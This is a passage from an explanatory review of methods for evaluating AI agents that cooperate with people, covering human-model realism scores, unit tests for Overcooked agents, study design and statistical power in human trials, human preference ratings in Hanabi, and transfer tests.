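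Regret is 0 when the score picks the most useful model and 1 when it picks the least useful. If the best agent averages 30, the worst averages 10 and the chosen one averages 13, the regret is 0.85.

Most realism scores first reduce each movement to a short list of numbers, and there are several ways to do this. The table covers some of the combinations.

| Realism score | Regret in driving | Regret in handover |
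|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, principal components | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, features learned by a network | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density, principal components | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Coverage, principal components | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Average difference in hand-picked features | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of the simulated movements with those of the recorded ones. Density is high when simulated movements fall where recorded ones are common, and coverage is the share of recorded movements that have a simulated one nearby. The ranges show how much the choice of training model depended on technical settings, such as the size of the network that produced the features. No score was a reliable way to pick a good training model in both tasks.

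The measure in the last row compares features such as speed, acceleration and the distance to the car in front. Choosing models by this measure gave the best model for driving and the worst for handovers. Even in driving, it was a strange measure of realism. The network chosen this way, a plain clone, crashed in 63% of its own runs. The random drivers crashed more than 90% of the time, yet their features matched real traffic better than those of the rule-based drivers, which almost never crashed. Averages over separate features can match real traffic even when a driver does the wrong thing at each moment.

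Matching the training model to the test model didn't guarantee the best result. An agent trained with the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule-based model that adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead, averaged a reward of 26.9 with the test version of the same model. Agents trained with any of the other five non-random models did better on the same test.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that erratic drivers give an agent useful practice with difficult situations. Agents trained with the completely random drivers did poorly, so difficulty alone isn't enough.

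These results don't show which human model would be best for an agent that works with real people. Every test partner was simulated, and the average reward gives the reckless and random drivers as much weight as the sensible ones, which favours agents that cope with erratic traffic. Each regret also depends on a single choice from only six or eight models. But the study gives researchers a good reason to train an agent with each candidate model and compare the agents directly.

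### How rarely researchers check predictions

A human model used as a training partner has to predict how people will respond to whatever the agent does. Recordings of people playing with people only partly test this. For example, the recorded cooks might usually step aside when their partner walks towards them with a soup because both have already settled on that route. A model cloned from these recordings can learn that approaching with a soup makes people step aside, even though a person might stand still if an agent suddenly came the other way.

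The direct test is to let the agent or the experimenter choose an action, have the model predict the person's response, and compare the prediction with what the person does. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, looked for such tests in 113 works from 1999 to 2026, mostly about systems that model other people or agents. They could classify the main evaluation in 106 of them:

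| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
|---|---|
| Whether the system achieved its goal | 40 |
| Predictions of what followed actions in recorded data | 32 |
| Judgements of what someone currently thinks or feels | 25 |
| How real people responded to an action the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

Only two of the nine works in the last row also scored a prediction of the response. They were a 2014 study of an educational game and a 2020 study of people's trust in robots. Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in the 25 works that used language models, and none met the standard.

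They count Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study as a partial case. The study compared the clone's predictions with what people did in real games, but the clone received only the current situation, not the agent's planned action. Both cooks move at the same time, so the agent's next move couldn't have been available to the clone anyway. But a prediction of the person's next few steps could take the agent's plan into account.

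The audit covers a sample of the field. Language models proposed the classifications, one author reviewed them all, and a second author independently checked the decisive cases. The researchers found both qualifying studies only through a later search specifically for such studies, so there may be others.

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment for a program that negotiates with people. At a chosen point, the program randomly sends one of two prepared messages, either a concession or a restatement of its offer with a reason. Before the message is chosen, the model being tested records how likely the person is to accept after each one. To pass, it must predict acceptance better than both a model given only the conversation so far and a model given only which message the program sent.

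The same design would work in Overcooked. When the agent and a person meet in a corridor, the clone would first predict how likely the person is to step aside if the agent walks on and if it waits. The agent would then do one or the other at random. Passing this test would show that the clone can predict how people react to the agent's behaviour, but training with the clone wouldn't necessarily produce a better agent. In the educational game study, the researchers chose a teaching policy that earned a lower reward when they used a model that predicted learners better.

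## Testing edge cases and real people

An agent that averages 200 points in Overcooked may get stuck in one game out of a thousand. If it scores zero in that game, its average falls by only 0.2 points. A study in which 60 people play five games each has about a 26% chance of including such a game. But if the public plays a million games with the agent, it will get stuck in about a thousand of them.

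In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) look for these failures with *unit tests*, an idea from software engineering. A programmer writes down an unusual input and the correct output, then checks that the program produces that output. For a cooking agent, the designers write down an unusual situation or partner and what any sensible cook would do.

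### Unit tests for a cook

The tests cover unusual situations, unusual partners, and partners that an agent can recognise only by remembering what they did earlier. The table gives an example of each.

| What the test covers | Set-up | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The partner holds a plate, a pot needs an onion, and the agent is better placed to fetch one | puts an onion in the pot |
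| Partner | The partner is carrying a soup and keeps trying to walk through the agent's square | moves out of the way |
| Partner, with memory | The partner has stopped moving, perhaps because the person has left the keyboard | picks up the soup and delivers it |

Knott and colleagues thought up some situations and found others by watching trained agents and by playing with them, often oddly on purpose. They left out situations with more than one reasonable response. Each situation has several versions, with the cooks and objects in slightly different places, because a learned agent may pass one version and fail another.

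Passing a test is evidence only about the cases tested. An agent that passes all 50 trials could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6%. The tests also don't measure how often each situation comes up with real people, so a higher pass rate could matter a lot or hardly at all.

### When tests and average reward disagree

Knott and colleagues used the tests to compare three ways of making an agent more robust:

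- **A better human model.** They replaced the clone with a planning program that chooses a job and a route, with human-like pauses and mistakes. It behaves sensibly even in situations that nobody recorded.
- **More human models.** The agent trained with 20 models instead of one.
- **More starting situations.** Training games began from situations in recordings of people playing together.

They also measured each agent's average reward with 20 human models kept out of training, half of them clones and half planners.

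| Change in training | Unit tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded starting situations | Better | Same with clones, lower with planners |
| One planner instead of one clone | Better on situations, otherwise the same or worse | Almost the same |
| 20 clones instead of one | Better | Higher |
| 20 planners instead of one | Mostly the same or worse | Mostly the same or lower |
| 10 clones and 10 planners instead of 20 clones | About the same | Higher |

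The recorded starting situations made agents more robust, but a researcher who looked only at average reward would have rejected them. That researcher would also have preferred the mixed group of models, whose advantage came entirely from one of the four kitchens. The test partners were also a mix of clones and planners, which made the test easier for agents trained with such a mix. None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the unit tests.

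The human models differed even more. When the clones were tested themselves, they passed only 21% of the tests on unusual situations, while planners fitted to human recordings passed 81%. Yet their average rewards were fairly close, at 71.8 for the clones and 77.7 for the planners. This supports the worry that training with a clone prepares an agent poorly for unusual play.

The memory tests are less convincing. A version of the planner with almost no memory passed 75% of them, so an agent can often pass without remembering what its partner did.

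### Scripted teammates for language models

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their benchmark has 240 tasks in which a scripted teammate causes a problem. For example, the teammate may know the decisive fact without realising that it matters, so the model has to ask for it. Other language models classify each message from the tested model, and the script uses that classification to choose the teammate's next prewritten line. Code then checks the final result.

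This benchmark separates teamwork from ability better than the Overcooked tests do. In Overcooked, an agent that fails to deliver a soup for an absent partner may be unable to find the serving area. Wu and colleagues first give each model the whole task alone, and count only the tasks it solves. They also run each task with a well-behaved teammate to check that the model can work in a team when nothing goes wrong.

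All 18 models tested did worse when the teammate caused trouble, by 20 to 47 percentage points. The leading models nearly always refused unsafe shortcuts but reached the best deal for the team in only 14% of conflicts. Models with almost the same general ability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. All the teammates were programs, though, so the scores don't show how well these models work with people.

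### Designing a study with people

Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness with human partners, but people varied so much that the tests would have needed huge samples. Study design can remove some of this variation.

Researchers can have each person play with one agent or with several. If different people play with each agent, one agent may happen to get the better players. If the same people play with both agents, researchers can compare each person's own scores. Suppose scores with the two agents vary equally and have a correlation of r across people. Having everyone play with both agents then requires only (1 − r)/2 times as many people for the same precision. With r = 0.5, that is a quarter as many, though each person plays twice.

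The drawback is that people improve as they play. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with one agent and then three with another. Scores were significantly higher in the second set (p = 0.009). If everyone had played with the agents in the same order, the second agent would have looked better than it was, so Siu and colleagues balanced the order to make practice raise both agents' scores about equally. Even with balancing, a habit learned with one agent can still affect play with the next.

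Participants should also not know which agent they are playing with, since their expectations can affect their play and their ratings. In the Hanabi study with 56 testers, Hu and colleagues disguised their agents with pauses that were longer when several moves looked about equally good. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) put people in a simulated waiting room for 5 to 25 seconds before they played with an agent, as if they were waiting for another person. Speed also affects the score, since a fast agent can deliver more soups without cooperating any better. Li and colleagues therefore limited the agents in their TALENTS study to the average speed of human players.

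Chance also affects which agent and which game people get. One training run may produce an unusually good agent, so *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* drew each participant's agent at random from eight runs of the same method, and Chaudhary and colleagues drew from five. In Hanabi, some shuffles of the deck make a perfect score impossible. In their other-play study, Hu and colleagues had two people play each deck, one with each agent. This makes the comparison fairer, but Siu and colleagues object that the study's two decks cover very little of the game.

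A study also needs pairs of people for comparison. An average of 17 points in Hanabi looks better beside the 14.5 that human experts averaged with the same testers. The human pairs should play under the same conditions as the human-agent pairs. Strangers who can't talk are a fair comparison for a new agent, but they may do much worse than friends who have agreed on conventions.

Researchers should decide in advance whose games to leave out. If people stop playing because the agent is frustrating, removing them for inactivity hides one of the agent's failures. In Carroll and colleagues' study, the advantage over self-play was significant only when some games were excluded, so it helps to report results with and without exclusions.

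A study with people shows how well an agent handles new settings only if the agent hasn't trained in them. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* tested agents with 20 people in five kitchens the agents hadn't trained in. The paper's own agent outscored the others in every kitchen except the hardest.

### How many games are enough?

The second Hanabi study by Hu and colleagues shows how many games a small difference can require. Experts averaged 22.23 points with the three-step agent and 21.21 with the ordinary best response, with standard errors of 0.52 and 0.59. If we treat the games as independent, the standard error of the difference is

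√(0.52² + 0.59²) = 0.79

The difference of 1.02 points is therefore about 1.3 standard errors (z = 1.02 / 0.79), below the 1.96 required for significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.6 points, so the three-step agent could be slightly worse or clearly better.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study finds a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. If the true difference were 1.02 points, a study of this size would have a power of only about 25%.

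To find the number of games needed, multiply each standard error by the square root of its number of games. This gives standard deviations of about 5.5 points over 113 games and 6.2 points over 111 games. For 80% power, the number of games per agent is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5.5² + 6.2²) / 1.02²

With unrounded figures, the study would need about 520 games per agent, or 1,040 in total. At 20 games per expert, that would require about 52 experts, whereas a dozen or so could have supplied the games actually played. Detecting a difference of two points would require only about 136 games per agent.

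The calculation could overestimate or underestimate the number of games needed. Each expert played with both agents, so comparing each expert's average score with one agent to their average with the other might require fewer games. If each person instead played ten games with only one agent, and scores from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the study would need 2.8 times as many games, or nearly 1,500 per agent.

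### Why people may dislike a high-scoring agent

In a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, 29 people played with an agent trained by other-play and with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), though the sample was too small to show that the agents were equally good. The participants nevertheless preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand.

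Three people scored 24 out of 25 points in a game with the other-play agent, but all three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

Participants' comments help explain this. One complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". A person sees each move but can't see what the score would have been with another partner, so a move that looks senseless may hurt trust even if the game ends well. Experienced players disliked the agent most, probably because it broke conventions they rely on.

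Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 241 people and eight agents. The correlation between the team's score and people's ratings of its teamwork was 0.35, which means the score accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Without an agent that moved at random, the correlation was 0.20, or about 4% of the variation.

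Participants could press a button when a move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card wouldn't fit. Ratings were also lower for agents that more often discarded cards they had enough information to identify as playable. The researchers estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in these discards is associated with a rating 9 points lower on a 35-point scale. But this estimate extrapolates beyond the data, because apart from the random agent, no agent made such discards more than about 0.5% of the time in games between programs.

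The larger study also weakens the case that people prefer hand-written rules. Off-belief agents, which learn without human data, received some of the highest ratings. SmartBot and the other-play agent were rated about equally. The earlier study's different result may be due to its more experienced players.

Ratings sometimes agree with scores. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people playing Overcooked seemed to prefer an agent that clearly outscored a self-play agent. Preferences may depend more on behaviour when the difference in score is small or hard to notice.

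Researchers also ask participants different questions in different studies, which makes the ratings hard to compare. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two standard questionnaires and tested them with 409 people across three studies. In one, participants rate how cooperative their partner was in a single interaction, and in the other, they rate whether the pair felt like a team. Both have versions for human partners, so researchers can compare an agent with a person on the same scale.

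### Same score, different division of work

A team's score doesn't show who did the work. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) therefore asks participants separately whether their partner contributed to the soups and whether it responded to their attempts to work together. An agent that cooks everything itself would do well on the first question but badly on the second.

McDonald and Gonzalez recorded who delivered each dish across 20 games in a version of the Cramped Room kitchen. After exclusions, the data covered 18 pairs of people and 23 people who each played with a self-play agent. The human pairs improved steadily, while the human-agent teams' scores did not change significantly.

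People in the human-agent teams gradually delivered a larger share of the dishes, apparently preferring this to putting onions in the pot. An average over all 20 games would have hidden this change. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people were still learning, but their progress didn't show in the score because the agent could do most of the task alone.

The researchers present these studies as demonstrations of their software, and the samples are small. They also recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed in ways other than their partners. Deliveries are only one part of the work, so a person who delivers more soups may be doing less of something else.

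### Practising with an agent, then playing with a person

People can adapt to an agent in ways that don't help them play with anyone else. For example, they might learn to avoid the corner that a self-play agent always walks through. A *transfer test* checks for this by having people practise with an agent and then play with a new person. If the agent behaves like a person, the practice should help.

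Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*. In their version of Overcooked, a waiter knows what the customers want and recommends dishes, while a chef knows which ingredients are left and does the cooking. Each has to learn how the other makes decisions.

The test had four steps:

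1. Fourteen people played ten games each, controlling both roles. A program sorted their games into three styles of play.
2. New participants practised as waiters for 75 minutes with a human chef, a chef that imitated the recorded players, or a scripted chef that followed the waiter's recommendations. A fourth group had no practice.
3. Each waiter played three games with a human chef whose style matched the one assigned for practice.
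4. Each waiter also played three games with a human chef who had a different style.

During practice, teams with human chefs scored highest. Teams with the scripted chef scored 0.13 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and teams with the imitating chef scored another 0.29 below that. Yet waiters rated the two artificial chefs about equally, and mostly lower than the human chefs.

In the games with new human chefs, the four groups' scores did not differ significantly. Even the waiters who had practised with people did not clearly outscore those with no practice. Because the study found no benefit from either kind of practice, it can't show whether an artificial partner prepares people as well as a human one does.

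The sample may have been too small. Judging from the published statistics, this comparison included about 33 waiters, or eight per group. At that size, a comparison of two groups has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. The practice sessions also included video replays of the chef's work, unlike the later games. The researchers added the group without practice afterwards. Chang and colleagues recommend checking that people have finished learning before the test and choosing scenarios in which the partners need each other.

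### What each test can show

| Test | New partners | New settings | People who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-play between agents | Reveals clashes between separately trained agents, but not how people would play | Can cover thousands of kitchens | Shows nothing about people |
| Human proxy | Reveals overfitting to one human model, but misses people unlike those recorded | Is useful only where the proxy still acts like a person | Shows little, since most proxies don't learn during play |
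| Unit tests | Check responses to chosen behaviours, but not how common those are | Check unusual situations, but a new kitchen needs its own tests | Can include a scripted change of behaviour, but not a person's reaction to the agent |
| One short session with people | Shows results with people like the participants, but can miss rare habits | Covers only the kitchens used | Shows early adaptation, mixed with practice at the game |
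| Repeated games with people | Shows whether early problems last, usually with fewer people | Covers only the kitchens used | Shows changes in score and division of work, but needs a change of partner to separate adaptation from practice |
| Transfer test | Shows whether people's practice helps with new people, but not whether the agent can work with them | Tests this only if the later games use a new setting | Shows whether habits learned with the agent are useful elsewhere, if practice has a measurable effect |
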